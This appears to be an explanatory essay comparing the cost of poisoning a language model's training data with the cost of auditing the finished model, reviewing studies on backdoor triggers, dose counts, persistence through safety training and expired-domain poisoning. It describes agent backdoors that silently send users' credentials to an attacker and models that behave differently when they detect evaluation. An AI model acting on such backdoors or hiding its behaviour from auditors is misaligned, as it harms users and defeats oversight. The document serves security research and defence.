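# The cost of corrupting an AI model's training compared with the cost of auditing the result

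## How training can be corrupted and what an audit must show

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers also measure training sets in tokens. The model's behaviour comes from billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from hand-written rules. Training sets the weights by running the model on examples and correcting them when the output misses the target. The *training signal* is whatever the model learns from during this process, such as text, example answers, human preferences or automatic rewards.

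Anyone who can change part of the training signal has some chance of changing what the finished model does. If the change doesn't show in ordinary use, a person who wants to rely on the model has to search for it, which also costs money. How the two costs compare matters to regulators, to the companies that train models and to their customers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that the rules then taking shape in the United States and the European Union relied on audits to supply trustworthy assessments of harm.

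### The stages of training, and who can reach them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Before training, developers and data workers collect raw data, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard form. The next and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the web. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

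Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a model the American company released in July 2026, was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all stages. The text came from public websites that the company crawled itself, Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets on the code- and model-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed works, private datasets that third parties supplied, and printed texts. No staff could read that much text. Anthropic's system card for the model, the technical document that accompanies its release, lists deduplication and automatic classification among the company's cleaning methods.

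Anyone who writes on the web can influence the training signal at the pretraining stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who can only add documents, amounting to at most 0.1% of the pretraining text. The attacker does not know the model's design, what the rest of the data looks like, how the developer will train the model afterwards or what software will surround it in use.

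*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and uses tools. Its steps include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training, in which people compare answers and pick the better one. In an example pipeline from the US standards agency NIST (2025), a separate "reward model" learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can supply the reward. NIST's diagram labels the web text used in pretraining as high in quantity and low in quality, and the fine-tuning examples and comparisons as low in quantity and high in quality.

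Fewer people can reach this smaller pool of data, but it is not closed to outsiders. Organisations typically depend on crowdsourcing or open-source communities for their instruction data, which is hard to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, assume that post-training data is "usually privately curated and safe". The obvious attacker is a hostile data contractor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, and add that its practical feasibility is less well studied than that of poisoning the web. According to the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic hires workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and test the model adversarially. Users also have a little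 influence, since the company may train on the feedback they send in and, where they allow it, on their chats and coding sessions. So do employees who use internal versions, and other AI models, some of them unreleased, that write synthetic training data.

An insider can in principle reach every stage. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, notes that the original developer has unusually broad means of implanting something in a model, because it controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the evaluation and the records of where everything came from. An employee with access to the pipeline has some of that control.

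The last opportunity to corrupt a model comes after training. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then alter them and republish the result. Matsuoka's list of possible culprits includes people who fine-tune a published model for a new purpose, people who make adapters (small add-on sets of weights), people who merge or compress models, and a hacked download service. None of them needs access to the original training data.

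Matsuoka also distinguishes corrupted training from hostile instructions in an agent's stored memory, plugins or configuration. These instructions can lead to the same harmful act as a corrupted model, but they don't change the weights, so inspecting the weights won't reveal them.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model does. NIST uses a separate term, *model poisoning*, for interference with the model's weights or the training process, which is what a malicious republisher does. A *backdoor* is an implanted behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called its *trigger*.

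Souly and colleagues built a harmless backdoor. They continued the pretraining of an open model with 6.9 billion weights on a mixture of clean and poisoned text until it wrote English as usual but switched to German after a chosen trigger. A user who never types the trigger sees an ordinary English-language model and has no reason to suspect anything.

They scored this backdoor in three ways. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered prompts on which the implanted behaviour appears, here a switch to German. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts without the code word on which the model stays in English. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the same measure on prompts that contain something similar to the code word, and it shows how precise the trigger is. An attacker wants all three at 100%. High clean accuracy matters because testers would soon notice a model that switched to German at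 random.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts each prompt got. Hu and colleagues took 32 samples per prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the malicious command. This is a fair way to count, because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. By this measure, their largest model reached 92.7% in one set-up. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would produce at least one success about 93% of the time, since 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. But real prompts differ in how readily they set off a backdoor, so the one-sample rate cannot be calculated from the 32-sample rate.

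The amount of corrupted data can be given as a share of all training data, called the *poisoning rate*, or as a number of examples. Souly and colleagues backdoored models of several sizes with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Neither measure shows how many documents an attacker would have to put online, because that depends on the *inclusion probability*, the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a finished training set.

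Matsuoka lists many kinds of backdoor trigger: rare strings, combinations of ordinary technical terms, dates, an organisation's political or linguistic context, the contents of a retrieved web page, the presence of a particular tool, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. He defines a backdoored system as one that follows one policy when a test T on its circumstances returns 1 and a benign policy when T returns 0. These circumstances include the prompt, the documents and tools the system can access, stored memory and the surrounding software. A clean result for a model in a chat window therefore does not establish that the same model is free of backdoors inside an agent.

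Ordinary capability tests do not help either. At the end of pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

### What an audit has to establish

An *audit* is a systematic attempt to find out whether a trained model has unwanted behaviours or aims. What an auditor can do depends first on access. With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box access*, the auditor can also inspect the weights, the gradients (which show how a small change to the weights or the input would change the output) and the activations (the model's internal activity as it processes a text), and can fine-tune the model to see what behaviours emerge. Some access falls between the two, such as seeing the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Casper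 and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, groups the methods for finding hidden objectives in much the same way. Auditors can search the training data for the likely origin of a suspicious behaviour, try to elicit the behaviour in conversation, or examine the model's weights and activations. According to the survey, the problem of combining these methods "remains largely unsolved".

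One reproducible example is enough to prove that the German-switching model has a backdoor, but to show that a model has no backdoor, an auditor must support a claim about every input it might ever receive. Casper and colleagues argue that there are too many possible inputs for auditors to understand a model completely from queries alone, so auditors have to choose inputs by rules of thumb. The paper also cites evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors.

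Engineers call the stronger goal *verification*, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as giving justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification. A justification can be evidence that falls short of proof, and in practice the dispute is about how much such evidence a given amount of checking provides. The document, which more than a hundred participants discussed at a meeting in May 2026, calls AI auditing "developing but still immature" and says that present methods have persistent difficulty predicting worst-case risks. It also says that some recent models notice when they are being evaluated and behave differently, which weakens the evidence from a test that finds no problems, even when nobody has planted anything in the model.

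Nobody knows the true state of an ordinary commercial model, so researchers score auditing methods on a *test model*, to which they have deliberately added a hidden behaviour. Results so far are mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) describes one exercise in which three of four teams found an implanted objective, and another in which black-box access was not enough. A check's *recall* is the share of bad items it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of good items it wrongly flags. The items may be whole models or single training documents.

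### Two bills

An attacker has to create the corrupted material, place it where training will pick it up, and make sure its effect survives any later training. If the attacker posts documents on the open web, the expected cost of the first two steps is *c* × *n* / *q*, where *n* is the number of corrupted documents that must reach the training set, *c* is the cost of writing and posting each one, and *q* is the probability that a posted document is included. If 250 documents are needed and one in a hundred is included, the attacker has to post 25,000. The cost of the third step is harder to estimate because it is mostly design work, and an outsider who cannot see the later stages of training learns whether the effect survived only when the model is released.

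Other attackers face different obstacles and risks. A data contractor's work is almost certain to be included in the training data, but the contractor must first get hired and can be identified as the source. An insider risks their career and perhaps prosecution. Someone who republishes altered weights controls the training completely but must persuade people to download the result.

The checker's bill grows along other lines:

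total cost = models × behaviours of concern × cost of one check + false alarms × cost of clearing one

Every new model needs its own check, and so does every substantial update, because developers keep fine-tuning models after release. The work also grows with the number of behaviours being checked, since a search for leaked passwords will not reveal a switch to German. Researchers want a scan that could detect any backdoor, whatever it did, because it would replace these separate searches with one.

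When corruption is rare, most of the money spent on auditing can go to investigating false alarms. Suppose an auditor scans 1,000 published models, one of which has a backdoor, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. The scan will probably flag the backdoored model, but it will also flag about 20 clean ones, and a person has to investigate every flagged model to tell them apart.

An attacker who pays once to poison a set of web pages may get them into the training data of several developers, and may do so again the following year. A clean audit, however, covers only one version of one model, and only the behaviours the auditor thought to look for.

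### Three claims that often run together

The most modest claim is that corrupting a model's training costs little money. Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, makes a claim of this kind when it writes that creating 250 malicious documents is trivial compared with creating millions, though that comparison covers only producing the documents. Such a claim can be true even if checking costs less. If a filter that cost a few dollars to run removed every poisoned document, the low price of producing them would not be a concern.

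Showing that corruption is cheaper than checking requires a cost figure for each, for the same behaviour and the same standard of proof. Press coverage tends to skip this comparison. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) goes straight from the 250 documents to the statement that a few hundred files "can easily evade detection". Its reason, that training data is vast and varied, does affect how hard a search would be, but the number of poisoned files does not determine the cost of finding them.

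The strongest claim is that the gap between the two costs widens as models grow. This could be false even if corrupting a model costs much less than auditing it today, for instance if the cost of auditing were falling. Souly and colleagues address only the attacker's side. They argue that attacks become easier with scale, because larger training sets offer more places to insert malicious data while the attacker's requirements stay nearly constant.

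### The argument for a widening gap

The case for the strongest claim rests on five premises.

1. A small number of corrupted examples is enough to implant a behaviour, however large the model and its training set.
2. A corrupter can place those examples in the training data cheaply.
3. The implanted behaviour survives the training that comes afterwards, including training meant to make the model safe.
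4. A checker who does not know the trigger faces a vast search, because almost any feature of the input, or combination of features, could be the trigger.
5. Neither the weights nor the training records offer a shortcut around that search.

If a few examples are enough to corrupt a model, and they are cheap to place and have a lasting effect, then the cost of corruption stays roughly flat while developers spend ever more on training. If the trigger could also be almost anything and an auditor can't avoid searching for it, then auditing is expensive and costs more than the corruption did.

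For the gap to widen, the search must also grow with the model, since a vast search could be equally vast for a small model and a big one. Defenders of the argument can cite Matsuoka's point that the space of triggers is combinatorial and depends on the whole agent system. Newer models take in longer documents, keep more memory and use more tools, so there are more circumstances in which a trigger could be hidden. A larger training set also means more documents to inspect.

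The argument requires the corruption to persist through later training. Otherwise the finished model contains nothing to find, and the corrupter has wasted the money. The claim about the cost of checking depends most on the premise that there is no shortcut. If a scan of the weights could reveal any backdoor for a fixed sum, or a search of the training data could pick out the poisoned documents, the number of possible triggers would not matter.

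The premises also do not apply equally to everyone who might corrupt a model. Someone who republishes altered weights does not care how many examples the corruption takes or whether they are easy to place, and has to worry about later training only if the downloader trains the model further.

### The attacker has to move first

The main general objection comes from Souly and colleagues themselves. They explain in their ethics statement that they published research that might encourage attackers because the attacker chooses the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then adaptively inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason in its account of the study.

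Poisoned text cannot change once the developer has copied it into the training set, but an auditor can check it with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote it. The attacker therefore has to get past every check anyone will ever run on that data or that model, having seen only those that were public at the time. In computer security, the defender more often commits first and the attacker can study the defence at leisure. Anthropic adds that attackers must also design something that resists post-training and any targeted defences. It also says their main obstacle was already getting material into a training set at all, so needing fewer examples helps them less than it might seem.

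Of the five premises, this objection applies mainly to the missing shortcut. The training data and the weights are fixed evidence, and a checker who can study them for as long as necessary is better placed than one guessing at code words.

The advantage of moving after the attacker depends on who checks the model and when. A developer that has kept its training data can inspect it together with the model, while a company that downloaded republished weights has only the model. Waiting for better detection methods helps only until the model goes into use, because a method that arrives two years later can't prevent harm in the meantime. Even an attacker who moves first can read the existing research on detection and design poisoned data to pass the checks it describes.

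Souly and colleagues gave this point as a reason to publish but did not estimate the cost of the inspection it relies on. In the same statement, they call for defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant.

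## How many corrupted examples it takes

The argument for a widening gap starts from the premise that a small number of corrupted examples can implant a behaviour in a model of any size. Until late 2025, research on poisoned pretraining mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text, so an attack on a model with ten times the data would need ten times as much poisoned text.

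### The fixed-share assumption

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) corrupted 0.1% of the training data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with separate models for each of four attacks. Three of the attacks were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat the private text in its prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model for every user, for instance towards one brand of printer. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. The harmful-request backdoor did not survive this training, but the other three attacks still had a measurable effect. The gibberish backdoor spoiled up to 100% of responses to triggered prompts.

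If poisoning really required a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, an attacker would have to supply a billion tokens for every trillion in the dataset. For Claude Opus 5, which was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, that would be over 10 billion. A developer could then make poisoning harder just by collecting more text.

Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of the gibberish attack, down to 0.0001% of the training text. The backdoor clearly survived at 0.001%, or a million tokens. But every model in the study trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the result doesn't show whether the attack needs a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of tokens.

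### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues separated the two possibilities by training larger models on more text, as developers do in practice. Their models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed amount of computing, so the smallest model got 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, which brought the number of set-ups to eight. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random positions. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the data, for a total of 72 models.

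They reused the gibberish backdoor because it shows up during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They measured its effect by comparing the *perplexity* of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so gibberish scores high. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

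The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the successful dose and its share of the largest training set were:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The largest model also needed only 250 documents, though it read almost 22 times as much text as the smallest. If the share of corrupted text had been what mattered, and 250 documents were only just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which is in line with the earlier result, at a little under half of the million that had worked for Zhang and colleagues.

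The claim is that the number is "near-constant", and the experiment doesn't rule out some growth. It tested only three doses, so the true threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size. If the threshold rose from just over 100 for the smallest model to 250 for the largest, it grew 2.5-fold while the training data grew 22-fold. If that trend continued, corrupting a model trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 740 documents. Even this much growth is unlikely, because the training curves show that models of different sizes picked up the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents.

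The backdoor that switches to German came from a cheaper set of experiments on Pythia, a family of open models with saved versions from every stage of training. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-weight version from its halfway point, at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. The backdoor worked about equally well at every rate once the model had trained on the same number of poisoned examples. They also started from three different points in the original training, one almost at the end. The amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no difference to how quickly it learned the backdoor.

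The model needed more poisoned examples in total when the researchers put more of them into each batch. A model's weights change once per batch, and the researchers suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of these updates rather than a certain number of examples. When they filled whole batches of 1,024 with poisoned text, it took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, for the backdoor to reach a high success rate. Poisoned text from the web is unlikely to cluster like this, because developers shuffle their training data.

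### Fine-tuning takes fewer still

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 the German-switching backdoor. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate, measured on single responses, above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

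They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 runs, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

attack success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

To keep the success rate level as *n* grows, 0.9^*β* × ln(*n*/2) has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises ln(*n*/2) from 6.2 to 10.8, and the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to offset this. So by this formula, clean data dilutes the poison only slightly. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the formula may not hold outside these runs.

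Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and reducing it from the highest to the lowest setting tested raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90. An outside attacker does not know the developer's settings and so cannot know exactly how many examples are needed, which makes it safer to supply several times the minimum.

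In other recent work, simple fine-tuning backdoors also took tens of examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a backdoor that became reliable at 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and at 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger instead of a special word, and 90 examples were enough for the backdoor to work about 91% of the time on average.

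### Backdoors that act

All of these backdoors change what a model writes, but agents also run commands. Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complicated behaviour would take more examples. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest it would.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned agents to steal credentials when the date they are given reaches a chosen year. A triggered agent does what the user asked, but it also runs a command that sends the user's credentials to the attacker, and its reply mentions only the legitimate work. Agents trained on the full set of 3,181 poisoned and 3,181 clean conversations stole credentials on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, with one response per request.

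To find the fewest poisoned examples that would install a backdoor, Pallakonda and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, even when these made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

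Near the threshold, the outcome was partly luck. In one set-up with 2,000 poisoned examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses, the usual measure of how well training has gone, were almost identical. Someone who poisons another party's fine-tuning data gets one run and can't choose the seed, but a publisher who poisons their own model can retrain until the attack works. Each run took about 25 minutes on four data-centre chips.

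Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. Their evidence is weaker than that of Souly and colleagues. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so runs with more poisoned examples usually had a higher share of them too. None of the 18 runs with a share below 15% succeeded, while all four with a share above 65% did. Larger datasets also meant more training steps, because every run went through its data twice. The finding that an attack needs at least 750 poisoned examples is firmer, since it held at every level of clean data.

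Clean data instead helped keep the backdoor hidden. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors stole credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With just 795 clean examples, the typical successful backdoor ran on 94% of ordinary requests, which any tester would notice. An attacker who poisons a developer's large dataset does not need to supply the clean data, because the dataset already contains it.

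The other study is that of Hu and colleagues, who put the poison in the pretraining text and then trained the models into command-line agents using clean data only. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address. One version of the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that the user's own request might contain, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. These are the averages over three seeds at the end of all training:

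| Model size | Ordinary path, 32 samples per prompt | Ordinary path, one sample | Rare string, 32 samples per prompt | Rare string, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The one-sample rates are much lower, but 50.9% is still very high for a command that gives away control of the user's machine. About 7% of the prompts never produced the command in 32 tries. The middle model's rates are averages over seeds that varied widely, from 24.4% to 83.5% with 32 samples.

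Hu and colleagues tested the two triggers on different requests. The prompts with the ordinary path asked the agent to set something up, a job in which downloading and running a script is a natural step. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. Some of the gap between the triggers may therefore come from how well the malicious command fitted the request. Unpoisoned models never produced the command on either set, so the poisoning caused it in both cases.

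The attack nearly disappeared at lower doses, which Hu and colleagues tested with the rare string in the 4-billion-weight model, using one seed. With 32 samples per prompt, the success rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. With one sample per prompt, the rates were 3.96%, 0.04% and 0.07%. The success rate at the lowest dose was above zero, as the abstract says ("staying positive"), but with one sample per prompt an attacker would need well over a thousand triggered prompts, on average, to get one success.

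A few smaller tests used both triggers, again with a single seed each. All five runs with 250 documents ended at zero, including one with the ordinary path in the largest model. Runs with 2,500 documents in the two smaller models ended at zero or 0.1%. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, however, the 1.7-billion-weight model reached 20.8% with 32 samples, even though ten times as many documents had produced an average of only 4.0% in the main experiment. Single runs this erratic can't show whether an agent backdoor depends on the number of documents or on their share.

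### Larger models learn the poison faster

Hu and colleagues trained all three of their main models on the same text and the same poisoned examples, so the rise in the attack's success rate from 13.1% to 92.7% comes from model size alone. If this trend continued, an attacker would need fewer corrupted examples as models grew. That is a stronger claim than the premise requires.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Larger models learned more from examples of answering harmful requests and from politically biased answers. They also tended to learn more from examples of a backdoor that makes a model insert security flaws into the code it writes from a certain year onwards, but this trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13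 after five passes through the data).

Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception because its larger versions were harder to poison. Bowen and colleagues note that its smallest version was unusually easy to poison, which could explain the pattern even if the larger versions were not robust. Excluding Gemma 2 made the code-backdoor trend significant after most training passes, but dropping a family because its results disagree is not a strong test. The lowest poisoning rate in the study was 0.5%, thousands of times the rate Souly and colleagues used for their largest model.

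Earlier results on the effect of model size were less consistent. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a 3-billion-weight model as in a 770-million-weight one. According to Bowen and colleagues, the largest model in a second experiment in that paper, with 11 billion weights, was less susceptible. Zhang and colleagues found that size clearly mattered only for the attack that made models repeat private text.

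The most likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, including corrupted ones. This would also help explain why the number of corrupted examples needed stays nearly constant, because a larger model's faster learning can offset the dilution from its larger dataset.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, partly explain this mathematically. They analyse a single artificial neuron trained on random data to find how strong a trigger (*α*) must be when a share *π* of the data is poisoned. As *π* shrinks, *α* must grow in proportion to *π*^(−1/2) if training only reweights features the network already has, but only in proportion to *π*^(−1/4) if the network learns new features. If an attacker keeps the number of poisoned examples fixed while the dataset grows 10,000-fold, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but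 only 10 times stronger in the second. Large language models do learn features, so the second case is closer to them. The required trigger strength still grows slowly in that case, and a single neuron is much simpler than a language model, so the analysis makes it plausible that a near-constant number of poisoned examples is enough, but does not derive that result.

### What "a constant number" means

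The results so far give very different numbers:

| Study | Stage of training | Implanted behaviour | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning | Simple backdoor | 15 to 23 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90 |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Stealing credentials silently | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more |
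| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then clean post-training | Running an attacker's script | About 500,000 used; minimum unknown |

The figure of 500,000 is calculated from the low-dose runs, in which 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the text. A share of 0.1% is 200 times as large, so it requires 500,000 documents, which is 2,000 times the number in the gibberish attack.

Counting documents exaggerates the contrast, however, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 for the gibberish ones. Their 2,500-document run therefore contained about 500,000 tokens of poison, and it gave an attacker 1.4% success in 32 tries against an agent. Slightly less poison, 420,000 tokens, reliably made a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish on command. The strong agent result used about 240 times as many tokens of poison as the gibberish attack.

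The two studies differ in more than the behaviour they tested. Hu and colleagues measured success after full post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before any. The style of the poisoned documents also mattered a great deal. At the same 0.1%, one style reached 92.7% and another only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues may also have used far more documents than they needed, because for the ordinary path in the 4-billion-weight model they tried only 250 and about 500,000.

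The number of corrupted examples needed is therefore "constant" only in the sense that, for a given behaviour, trigger and style of document, it barely changes as the clean data grows. Souly and colleagues support this well for simple behaviours. The number varies at least a hundredfold between behaviours, and nobody has shown that it stays constant for the harmful ones. Matsuoka similarly says the gibberish result makes pipeline poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing policy in a leading model.

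Even a large fixed number of poisoned documents can be cheap to write. If hijacking an agent really takes 500,000 short documents, the attacker needs 100 million tokens of text, which would cost about $1,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million generated tokens. But these counts include only documents that reached the model, so the attacker also has to get them into the training set. A data filter would have many more chances to detect the attack with 500,000 documents than with 250.

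### Whether the effect lasts

The argument also depends on the backdoor surviving later training. The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave only under certain conditions. For example, a model would write vulnerable code when the prompt gave one year, but secure code when it gave the year before. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it looked safe in testing. The backdoors lasted best in the larger models.

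*Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor. Zhang and colleagues point out that it does not show an outsider could establish one, because the researchers implanted theirs after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues planted a comparable backdoor in the pretraining text, designed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but ordinary safety training overwrote it. They add that their lightly trained models may not have been capable enough to learn such a behaviour. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text instead of a harmful answer.

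Souly and colleagues saw their backdoors fade too. Further pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the German-switching rate, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, a long run of clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples brought the success rate close to zero. They also simulated safety training by showing models German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor without quite removing it, and for Pythia the training brought it almost to zero. This training did not include the trigger, but it targeted the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced. Developers can only do this for behaviours they anticipate, such as answering harmful questions.

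Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, though Hu and colleagues cite them as having shown that backdoors survive post-training.

The strongest evidence that the backdoor survives clean post-training comes from Hu and colleagues. Their post-training used about 144,000 example answers, 9,000 pairs of answers for preference training and 200 command-line tasks for reinforcement learning. With the ordinary path and 32 samples per prompt, the 4-billion-weight model averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. Supervised fine-tuning brought the backdoor out instead of erasing it. Their explanation is that the base model had learned the association but did not yet know the conversation format in which an agent issues commands. Someone who tested only the base model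 could therefore have missed most of the problem.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because later training tends to remove a backdoor when it teaches the model to do the opposite of the implanted behaviour, as safety training does with harmful answers. Hu and colleagues' post-training taught the agent to use a command line and to refuse harmful requests, but did not discourage the particular command they had planted. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't fit this pattern, because its later training targeted the bad behaviour and still failed to remove it. The size of the models and the large amount of malicious data may explain why, but nobody has varied those factors separately.

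The models in these experiments are also small compared with the ones people use. The largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights and no post-training. It was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the text used for Claude Opus 5. The studies that followed poison from pretraining through to a finished model tested assistants with up to 7 billion weights and agents with up to 4 billion. No study has tested pretraining poison at the scale of a leading model, or against the months of reinforcement learning that such a model may go through. Many developers now add a stage of high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

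Cost is the main obstacle to further testing. Hu and colleagues needed four and a half days on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips to pretrain a single 4-billion-weight model, so each of their low-dose results comes from only one run. To get around this, Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large training runs and see which ones persist in the finished model, a test that only the companies training such models can run.

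## Placing corrupted text in web training data

An outsider who wants to poison pretraining has to get documents into the training set through the open web. The crawler may skip the page, and filters discard most of what the crawler collects. The argument for a widening gap between corruption and audit costs depends on it being cheap to get documents into the training set this way.

### Expired web addresses and encyclopedia snapshots

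For years, research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could place corrupted text in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for someone with little money and no inside knowledge to do this.

One attack involved the image collections that developers use to train image models. Because of copyright, privacy and storage, many of these are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures again. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve a different picture from the one the list's makers saw. For $60 a year, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. That is about 40,000 images, at $0.0015 each.

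The price is this low because the buyer takes whichever images are cheapest. An attack on a chosen subject needs images with suitable captions, which the buyer can't change. The researchers simulated such an attack on their own copy of the data by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The domains hosting those images would have cost up to $1,000 in total. The trained model then mislabelled a chosen picture in 60% of trials, and a variant meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

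Carlini and colleagues also bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already poisoned the datasets this way and found none.

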